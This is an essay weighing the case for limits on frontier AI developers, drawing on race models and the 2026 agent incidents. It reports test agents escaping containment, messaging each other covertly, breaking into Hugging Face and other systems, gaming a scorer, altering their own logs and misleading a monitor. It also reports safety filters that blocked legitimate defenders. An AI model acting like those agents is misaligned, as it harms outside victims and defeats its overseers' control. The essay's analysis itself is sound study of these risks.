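If its rival is careful, company A gets 76 by being fast and 50 by being careful. If its rival is fast, A gets 45 by being fast and 19 by being careful. A does better by being fast in both cases, and so does its rival, so each ends up with 45 when both could have had 50 by being careful. This can happen even if neither company is reckless, because a manager who would much prefer that everyone took care still does worse by being the only one who does.

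These figures count only the companies' money. Suppose a disaster would also cost outsiders 1,000, ten times the prize. If one company switches from careful to fast while its rival stays careful, it gains 26, the rival loses 31 and outsiders face an expected loss of 50. Together they are 55 worse off, but the company making the choice considers only its own gain.

The example favours supporters of limits in one respect, because it assumes the prize is worth 100 whenever it arrives. If speed also benefited outsiders, for instance by bringing a medicine years earlier, that benefit would have to be worth about 58 for everyone together to break even.

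Fear of a disaster can keep both companies careful if the risk is high enough. If one fast company causes a disaster with probability *p*, a company with a careful rival can expect 80 × (1 − *p*) from being fast and 50 from being careful. Being careful is at least as good once *p* reaches 37.5%. At a risk of 20%, being fast is still better, 64 against 50, although two fast companies with independent risks would cause a disaster 36% of the time.

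Racing can still continue when *p* is above 37.5%. If the risks are independent, a company facing a fast rival gets 20 × (1 − *p*) by being careful and 50 × (1 − *p*)² by being fast, so speed is the better choice until *p* reaches 60%. Between 37.5% and 60%, each company does best by doing what it expects the other to do, so a believable promise to be careful could prevent a race. Below 37.5%, each company gains by breaking that promise.

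### What the formal models add

The best-known model of such a race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), predates OpenAI and Anthropic. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams, and a disaster at 0.

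If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e*. With *n* teams, the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway. These two effects balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), and the teams choose complete safety if that exceeds 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, *s* is 0.5 and disaster happens half the time. With five teams it happens 80% of the time. If the two teams mind each other's success only half as much, they choose complete safety.

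In this model, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the two hostile teams learn their own capabilities, or everyone's, because a team that knows it is weak, or sees a rival close behind, has more reason to take risks.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, numerically models three laboratories racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. The risk of catastrophe rises with the models' capability and the speed of the gains, and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. Arriving earlier improves a laboratory's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at one laboratory wipes out the stakes of all three.

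In Gan's main scenario, racing laboratories spend half of their computing power on capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would extend that to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%. This calculation leaves out losses to the rest of the world, so the laboratories would want to go slower out of self-interest alone if they could bind one another to the rule.

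If one of the three laboratories slows to the coordinated pace, the other two cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. A rule for everyone would reduce the risk about four times as much. Raising every laboratory's safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing power, without limiting speed, lowers the risk only to 54%, because the laboratories respond by racing harder.

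These figures are illustrations, as Gan says. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of competition so that the laboratories would choose the 50% he had assumed. The exercise therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to produce that choice, but not whether competition drives real laboratories. The 69 months also depend on cutting capability research to 0.06% of computing power, which is nearly a halt. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule still reduces it to about 4%. If the risk at full speed is below roughly 12%, the model can't reproduce the assumed race. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10%, though not for a takeoff at full speed.

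The main counterargument also comes from economists. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. The firms can change speed at any moment, while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. As in the two-company example, there are three ranges of danger. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is moderate, racing and pacing are both stable. If it is high, a permanent race is not stable. Pacing is easier to sustain when safety research moves faster or the firms are more patient.

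But Fudenberg and Koh's firms care about their own profits, so they hold back only when the danger to themselves is large. The public may want restraint at a much lower risk, and the argument for regulation is strongest when the risk falls between those two levels. Their result also depends on what each firm can see of its rivals' work. If a new model stays hidden inside a company for six months, and safety research advances at half the top speed of development, a firm that cheats can build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten this delay.

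Armstrong and colleagues seem to imply the opposite, that rivals should know less about each other. The conclusions differ because Armstrong's teams choose once and can't react, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can speed up to punish a rival that cheats. Companies that release several models a year are closer to Fudenberg and Koh's firms. Even so, an evaluator's report that a rival is only weeks behind could make a company hurry.

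Evidence on how people behave in such races is thin. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people playing in pairs. A safe move took a player one step forward. An unsafe move took them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately, but it raised their own risk of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The results did not support the researchers' advance predictions that players would be safer when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices.

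In further analysis, they found that players tended to copy their opponents, so an unsafe move by one made an unsafe move by the other more likely in the next round. If companies copy each other as these players did, both caution and recklessness could spread. The effect in the paper's title, that players who fall behind take more risks, was weaker than the copying effect and reached statistical significance in only one of the two fullest analyses. Players also risked only their own winnings and could not harm bystanders, so the experiment is evidence about rivalry but not about externalities.

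### How the companies have behaved

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, and dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The race model predicts that companies will keep such promises only while doing so requires little sacrifice. The change did not delay Anthropic or reduce its sales, but it did lose the company some credibility. It also supports Amodei's later argument that a slowdown needs the force of law.

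OpenAI did stop some of its work in August, after its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, to customers on 3 September. Anthropic, whose models had caused similar incidents, paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Both companies slowed parts of their work after incidents of their own, and both had a new model out by early September.

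OpenAI gave up more when it paused in September. After another incident, the company said it would stop training its most capable models, and stop running them with tools, until it had better safeguards, according to AP. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI has not published a figure for the loss that outsiders could check, but losing a planned release is plainly a larger sacrifice than losing two weeks. Google did not wait, and announced its next frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, with restricted access at first.

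Anthropic's delay in November is the best test of voluntary restraint because, by the company's account, no incident forced it. Anthropic loses at least six weeks in a close race. OpenAI published its proposal for shared limits hours later, but publishing a proposal does not take time away from training.

Amodei nevertheless believes that competition can spread good practice, which he calls a "race to the top". He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices won them over, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He also says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Outsiders can't easily verify this. Embedded evaluators are some evidence for his view. Anthropic committed to them in September, Altman pledged to do the same, and the White House Accord recommended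 similar steps. So far, though, rivals have been more willing to copy practices that barely slow them down than to copy a delay.

### "Go ahead"

David Sacks thinks the companies' ability to pause weakens their case for regulation. In a post on X in September, he answered Amodei's call for pacing with "go ahead". He argued that OpenAI and Anthropic set the frontier, so they should slow down if their unreleased models are dangerous enough to justify it. As Bolt (2026) puts it in the headline of *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, they don't need Washington's permission.

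Sacks added that slowing down would be good business, because the companies face enormous product-liability claims if a model enables a damaging cyberattack, and because customers dislike models that behave unpredictably. The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* also quotes his warning that for companies to demand their preferred rules in exchange for restraint "will look like blackmail". He told Bloomberg that companies have a basic duty to make their products safe and should not demand exemptions from antitrust or liability law in return. He was open to narrow rules on transparency and audits if the auditors are truly independent.

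Some of this argument is hard to rebut. No law stops a company from pausing, and the events of August to November show that companies can pause and survive. Häggström's demand for unconditional delay supports the same point, though he fears AI far more than Sacks does. A company that promises restraint only if everyone else agrees can also sound responsible without giving anything up.

The reply is that a company can slow itself but not the rest of the industry. In the two-company example, a company that stays careful while its rival moves fast gets 19, and the disaster may happen anyway. Sacks calls the industry a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic. If he is right, mutual restraint would be easier, because each company would have only one rival to watch. Google's September announcement is a reason to doubt that two companies could set the pace for everyone.

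Liability would work well in the example if companies could always pay. Suppose each company must pay for the damage its own speed causes. Whatever its rival does, being fast brings it 26 more than being careful and adds 5 percentage points to the risk of disaster. If a disaster costs outsiders more than 520, the expected bill exceeds the gain, and being careful becomes the better choice. But the disaster also destroys the prize, so the company has nothing left to pay with. Liability can deter harms that a company would survive, such as a costly data breach, but it is weakest against the catastrophes that supporters of limits fear most. Product liability also fits poorly where no product is on sale, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, although ordinary negligence law could still apply.

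Europe is about to try something close to what Sacks prefers. The EU's strict product-liability rules take effect on 9 December (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Under strict liability, a victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless.

Rivals that agree to slow down together may violate antitrust law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A pact to delay new models or spend less on research looks much like an agreement to limit output. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Sacks's advice therefore leaves each company free to slow down alone, which does the least good, and he objects to the antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate.

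The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. American courts condemn price-fixing outright but judge many other agreements by a "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Gan points out that Justice Department guidance applies this more lenient test to qualifying research ventures and standard-setting. A shared safety test would therefore be easier to defend than a pact on release dates or computing power. But a law firm that Gan cites says even the White House Accord, whose signatories promised to meet regularly to set safety standards, may raise antitrust concerns.

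The antitrust obstacle is substantive, because a safety pact can look like a cartel from outside. In the two-company example, rivals who agree to compete less earn 50 each instead of 45, and customers wait longer for the product. Gan's model has no prices, so it can't show whether customers would gain or lose, and he does not claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless. An exemption would let the companies write the terms themselves. A statute that imposed the same waiting period on every frontier developer would largely avoid the problem, because each company would be obeying the law rather than an agreement with its competitors.

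## What do the incidents and tests of 2025 and 2026 show about the danger?

Competition is a reason to limit AI companies only if their systems can do serious harm. The best evidence that they can comes from outsiders who suffered a loss and can confirm it. Unauthorised acts by models in a company's own tests are weaker evidence if they harm nobody, because tests often put models in unusual conditions. Simulations are weaker still, and expert judgement is weakest, since experts disagree and some work for the companies.

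### Attacks by criminals and spies

So far, people who used AI to attack others appear to have caused larger losses than AI agents acting without orders. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task step by step with little supervision. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority and registry data on over half a million companies.

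Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of working with ShinyHunters, an extortion network, stole over a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, from a technology provider. They posted it on a public website to pressure the victim to pay. In another theft, they took sign-in tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all of the work.

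Anthropic withholds these victims' names, so outsiders can check few of the figures. It is also unclear how much AI helped the attackers. ShinyHunters already had a record of large thefts, and Anthropic acknowledges that criminals worked in much the same way before AI. Anthropic argues that AI lets less skilled attackers work faster against more targets. That is plausible, but case studies don't compare attackers who use AI with similar attackers who don't.

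All the attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no malicious cyber activity on its stronger Fable and Mythos models. A limit on the next frontier model would not have stopped thefts that people carried out with models already on sale.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, though no one had told them to. OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models had fewer safeguards than the versions on sale. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that should have worked separately found a way to leave each other messages, and then reached the internet.

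Between 11 and 13 July the models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one and took a limited amount of private data. Over the following six days they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the models also broke into four accounts on four publicly available services.

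The damage was modest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company found no tampering with its public models. The company had to rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators, and it reported the attack to the police. Most of the agents' roughly 17,600 actions failed. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the analysis noted that the agent issued destructive commands to the cloud service only as simulations.

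OpenAI's slowness to notice the attack is more worrying than the damage. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company connected it to Hugging Face the next day. One of its teams had seen an agent using the improvised message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several such signs.

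This is the best-verified case of 2026, because the victim published its own account before the attacker came forward. OpenAI also let three outsiders investigate at its offices for six days. Two work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI risk. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report finding about 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

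The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI has also not published the instructions it gave the agents.

METR and Redwood found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had a way to produce answers to their test within hours of finding one another. Most of their later work, including the attack, went into learning how the automatic scorer worked so that it would accept those answers. Early accounts had said the agents attacked to find the answers. OpenAI says its scorer never made the check that the agents were trying to get around, so the attack did not improve their scores.

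The agents therefore did not need a hostile goal to cause harm. In its written reasoning, one agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and then cited its goal as a reason to continue.

The case also helps opponents of strict limits. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Hugging Face says this is not an argument against safety measures, but it does support letting defenders keep a capable model that nobody can switch off. But the attack also supports the concern about internal use, since OpenAI never planned to release the model that led it.

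### Were the tests at fault?

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that its models had got into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open.

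Claude Opus 4.7 took several hundred rows of data from a real company's database. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed during the hour or so it was online. A third, internal model compromised one company's application but stopped after identifying the target as real. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had been able to reach had noticed anything.

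Anthropic at first described these incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. That is the sceptics' best explanation, because it is not strange for a model to attack when it has orders to and believes it is in an exercise. Anthropic withdrew the explanation in September after a longer investigation, in which its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that they were reckless in pursuing the task.

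The same investigation found a fourth breach, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 test runs, had missed it. A wider search of 481 million records found no other case as serious. METR has agreed to examine all four cases independently.

A British test is harder to blame on a mistake in the set-up. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, though they had left out its cyber safeguards. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These results show that the behaviour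 happens outside the companies' own laboratories, but not how often.

The conditions of a test still matter a great deal. In July, 93% of the tasks that OpenAI's agents discussed on their message board came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the agents that drove the attack used a very large amount of computation. Conditions were even harsher in an October experiment, in which Trajectory Labs, a research company, gave agents an impossible task and repeatedly told them never to stop, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*. About 40 of them probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs a mathematics benchmark. When the researchers moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, some agents found the real one again. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could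 not confirm this.

These conditions make it risky to generalise to everyday uses, such as planning a holiday with a chatbot. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and found that the filters on its released Fable 5 model would have blocked the three main incidents. But companies will keep testing models without such filters, because they need to know what the models can do. The danger therefore depends partly on how well companies contain their tests, and in 2026 two leading companies failed to contain theirs.

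### Google, Meta and the Australian portal

The remaining cases are less thoroughly reported. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* gives several of them one line each, and Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* repeats findings by Reuters and a security company.

| Company and date | What happened | Source of the account |
|---|---|---|
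| Google, May 2026 | A Gemini model reached the internet through a faulty test set-up and got into the systems of three companies | Tribune Online |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | A research agent got into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme | Tribune Online |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A model sent the Philadelphia police a false anonymous tip about a homicide | Tribune Online |
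| Meta, late 2026 | Muse, Meta's assistant, read an employee's private messages in the Signal app | Reuters, from Meta's internal posts |
| xAI, late 2026 | Two agents tried 31 times in five days to get into staff accounts at another company, without success | NewCore, the company affected, which works on AI agent security |

The Australian case may be the most serious of these. YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026) reports that an agent opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal government server, and that Australia is conducting a forensic investigation. YAC News is a minor outlet, so the investigation's findings will be much better evidence than this article.

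The Meta case did little damage, but it happened while people were using the product, not during a test of its ability to carry out attacks. More than 24 posts by Meta staff described Muse doing things nobody had asked for. A company spokesman called Muse's access to Signal messages and its unprompted behaviour "isolated incidents", and blamed several of the concerning actions on hallucinations, the false statements that models sometimes produce.

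### What controlled tests measured

Controlled tests can add to the evidence from incidents by measuring how often an attack succeeds. In spring 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, on a simulated company network. Taking over the network required 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it got through 22 steps on average. The simulated network had no defenders, so the result is better evidence of the danger to poorly protected organisations than to a well-guarded bank.

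Anthropic built its own simulation of the July incidents, with a task that models could solve only by attacking a target outside the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Before doing so, the newer models always wrote, correctly, that the environment was a simulation, so their behaviour in a real system could be better or worse. One of Anthropic's chain-of-thought monitors would have missed the incident because it accepted the claim in Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

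The evidence on biological weapons is more reassuring, at least for models from 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Over eight weeks they attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled part of the work of making a virus. The main measure was how many people completed the core tasks. In the AI group 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

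Those percentages represent about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could have missed a fairly large effect. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though again not significantly. When the researchers pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI help could therefore have made success somewhat less likely, or increased it enough to worry a biosecurity official.

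The trial also tested only novices. An experienced biologist might get more from the same model because she would know which answers to trust, or less because she would need less help. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models had appeared by October 2026, so the result cannot rule out a larger effect today. It is still a good reason to doubt that a model's high score on a biology exam proves amateurs can now make weapons.

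### Is the fear a panic?

Some evidence supports Sacks's claim to CBS News in September that the fear was becoming a panic, because people have blamed AI for things it did not do. In November, failures hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that a contact in the technology industry thought superintelligence might be responsible. The explanations so far are a router installation at the aviation agency, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase and a network-capacity problem at Microsoft.

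Some frightening claims are forecasts. Amodei, for example, warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Hugging Face attack makes part of this scenario more believable, but nobody has shown that agents can keep control of even one company's network once its defenders know they are there. The company Amodei ran was also preparing to sell shares, and a warning that its technology is extraordinarily powerful can serve as advertising.

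Counts of incidents can mislead too. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, recorded 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, above the March peak of 10.5. But more people were using agents by then, and the July break-in had made journalists and users look for such incidents, so the count could rise even if each agent behaved as well as before. Parekh, citing Axios, writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. They have not said how many were serious, so the total is of little use in judging the danger.

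But the events of 2026 don't fit well with the suspicion that companies exaggerate the danger for profit. Hugging Face itself found the July attack, and a British government institute reported the August one. The disclosures have also hurt the companies. A dozen states are suing OpenAI over its alleged lack of safety measures, and California's complaint of 17 November cites the Hugging Face attack.

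The errors in the companies' early accounts mostly made the incidents sound less serious than they were. Anthropic had to withdraw its reassuring explanation and add a fourth breach, and OpenAI took a week to discover that its agents had attacked anyone. A company may well exaggerate what its next model will do, to attract investors, and understate what its current one has already done, to avoid legal trouble. Both tendencies are reasons to want outside examiners.

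### Losing control for good

The year's evidence supports concern that AI can help attackers break into computer systems and that agents can go beyond what anyone authorised them to do. The concern that people might permanently lose control of AI systems still rests on argument.

In September a United Nations scientific panel defined loss of control as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. By that definition, the computer scientist Stuart Russell is arguably right that significant loss of control is already happening. For about a week OpenAI could not stop its agents' attacks because it did not know about them. Once it found them, it shut down the tests and locked away the model that had led the attacks. A permanent loss of control would require systems that keep going after people have noticed and are trying to stop them, and no incident in 2026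 came close to that.

Some argue that AI agents could come to resist human oversight because some of the behaviors this would require have already appeared separately. Agents in the July attack coordinated without permission and tried to alter the logs of their own actions, and Mythos 5's reasoning misled a monitor. More capable models might combine these abilities and use them against the people overseeing them. One of the investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. The counterargument is that the agents were still trying to pass a test. In its four cases, Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task or of attempts to escape oversight. Lasting resistance would be a large step beyond overzealous work on a task, and nobody knows whether greater capability alone would produce it.

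Experts disagree widely about that step. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written for governments by a large international group of researchers, found that some experts consider loss of control implausible, others consider it likely, and the rest fall in between. It was published in February, before the July attack, so some contributors may since have changed their minds. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He has unusual access to the models, but his figure is a personal judgement that no incident or test can confirm.

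METR's assessments are less alarming. In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". Its confidence rested partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. Neither METR nor Anthropic knew then that an early version of the same model had broken into an outside system in January. That breach happened in a test and was far from catastrophic, but it shows that a clean record gives little reassurance when nobody has searched the logs.

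METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again judged the risk of catastrophe low, this time for the models Anthropic had in mid-July. But it disagreed with the company on one point, finding it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research.

METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. If so, a judgement that the risk was low in July may go out of date quickly. METR takes donations but no payment for its assessments, and it had about 11 weeks of internal data. Even so, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found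 most informative, so that confidential information would not help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but other researchers cannot check most of the best evidence behind them.

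## Why do opponents say that limits reduce what people can create?

Someone can accept that AI agents broke into real systems in 2026 and still oppose limits on the companies that built them. Limits also prevent some inventions, and opponents think lawmakers routinely underestimate that loss.

Opponents argue that new knowledge comes from many people trying things, most of which fail. Nobody can tell which attempts will succeed, so an official who has to approve each one will stop some good ones. Nobody counts what a stopped attempt would have been worth, because it leaves behind no product and no disappointed customers. Opponents therefore want governments to let people try things by default and deal with any harm afterwards, mainly by making those who caused it pay. This default is usually called permissionless innovation.

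### Knowledge that no office can collect

The first step in the argument comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no central planner could run an economy well, because much of the necessary knowledge exists only in scattered pieces. A shipper knows which vessel is about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which house is about to come up for sale. Little of this knowledge reaches a statistical office, but prices let people act on it anyway. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without knowing why.

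The same reasoning applies to AI tools. A nurse may notice that her patients misread their discharge letters and work out how a chatbot could rewrite them. No AI agency has this knowledge, and she can act on it only if she has access to the chatbot.

Hayek extended the argument to invention in *The Case for Freedom* (1960), an essay published by the Foundation for Economic Education, a free-market group. Progress, he wrote, depends on "a maximum of opportunity for accidents to happen". He argued that if people ran only the experiments that prevailing opinion considered sensible, they might one day predict the result of everything they did and have nothing left to learn. He acknowledged that freedom brings misfortune to people who deserve it no more than others do, and that it carries a possibility of serious failure even for the majority.

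The economist Julian Simon, who argued that a growing population makes the world richer, saw human ingenuity as central to economic growth. The blog Cafe Hayek (2022) quotes his 1996 book *The Ultimate Resource 2*, in which he says that the stock of knowledge is the main driver of progress and that lack of imagination slows it. *Simon, Julian (1932-1998)*, an entry on a libertarian reference site, uses oil as an example. Oil became a resource only when some people worked out what to do with it and others how to extract it cheaply. The benefit therefore depends on people being free to experiment. *The economic logic behind the ultimate resource* likewise places Simon's resource in people's imagination rather than in the ground or in books. Simon's argument leaves open whether AI tools add to people's imagination or replace it.

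### Freedom first, courts afterwards

Thierer (2016), in *Permissionless Innovation*, turned these ideas into a rule for policymakers: anyone who wants to restrict a new technology in advance should have to show, with a cost-benefit analysis, why experiments must stop. Otherwise, innovators should be free to go ahead, and society should handle problems as they arise through education, social pressure, industry standards and existing law. He warned that if a government plans for every worst case, the best outcomes will never happen. In an interview with the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, he said that restrictions on human creativity should generally be a last resort.

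Thierer's examples include the genetic-testing company 23andMe, which the Food and Drug Administration ordered in 2013 to stop marketing health information with its $99 home kit. The agency later let it offer only limited results. In Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation*, he also says that a strict precautionary rule would have banned planes, trains and cars, which were all dangerous at first and became safer because people learned from failures. In Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he describes approaches to AI ranging from a red light to a green light, with many mixtures between them, and discusses which end the law should start from.

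Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape and now runs a venture capital firm that invests in AI, made this claim much more dramatically. His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 imagines 50 billion people settling other planets, according to Fortune's *Marc Andreessen just dropped a ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’* (2023). TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Netscape founder Marc Andreessen* quotes its best-known passage, in which he says that any slowing of AI will cost lives and calls deaths that a blocked AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) argued that he went too far near the end of the essay. On 1 January 2026, his firm reposted a conversation about the essay, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), so it still seems happy to promote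 the message.

Andreessen argues that people who slow AI are responsible for the deaths it would have prevented, and he calls this "murder." By the same reasoning, people who refuse to slow AI are responsible for the deaths it causes. Settling his claim requires estimating both death tolls, which the word "murder" doesn't help us do.

Recent versions of the argument are more moderate. In *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*, Frazier (2026), who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, would let companies develop the great majority of AI applications, which he calls "Boring AI", without seeking permission first. He would limit intervention to proven risks at the frontier. He worries more about badly designed laws than about regulation itself. He cites proposals in Utah and Washington to make companies remind users, sometimes every hour, that they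 are talking to an AI companion. Nobody knows whether the reminders would work, and users might learn to ignore them along with more important ones. He wants evidence collected about the effects of such laws, and he wants the laws to expire unless legislators renew them. Lorica holds a similar position.

### What experts can know

Hayek's argument is strongest against an authority that decides what people may use AI for. An agency that had to approve the nurse's discharge letters would be guessing at the needs of a ward it has never seen. The argument is weaker when the question is whether a model can break into a server or help someone make a dangerous virus, because testers can investigate that in a laboratory and the answer doesn't depend much on local circumstances.

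Hayek conceded that suitably chosen experts might be best placed to command scientific knowledge, but added that this only moved the difficulty to choosing them. Amodei's testing principle relies on experts to about this extent.

Opponents can answer that AI testing isn't yet much of a science. If nobody can reliably determine what a model might later do, as Westover and Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue, then an official who blocks a model is guessing, but so is the company that releases it. That uncertainty is a reason to allow experiments when a wrong guess would do little harm, but a much weaker one when it could seriously harm strangers.

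Frontier development also looks little like the scattered experimentation Hayek described. A handful of companies decide what the most capable models will be, and millions of people experiment with the results. Hayek's argument supports freedom for those users much better than it supports freedom for the companies. But his objection to any single body with the power to stop others from trying still applies to a licensing agency, and it would apply equally to a company so far ahead that nobody could compete with it.

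### Losses that nobody counts

Officials have good reason to be more afraid of approving a harmful product than of blocking a useful one. If a model they approved helps someone shut down a hospital, there will be hearings and they may lose their jobs. But neither a chemist nor her future patients will ever know that a model officials blocked would have led her to a new antibiotic. Thierer quotes Jim Cooper, then a Democratic congressman from Tennessee, on the politics of this: "The future has no lobbyists."

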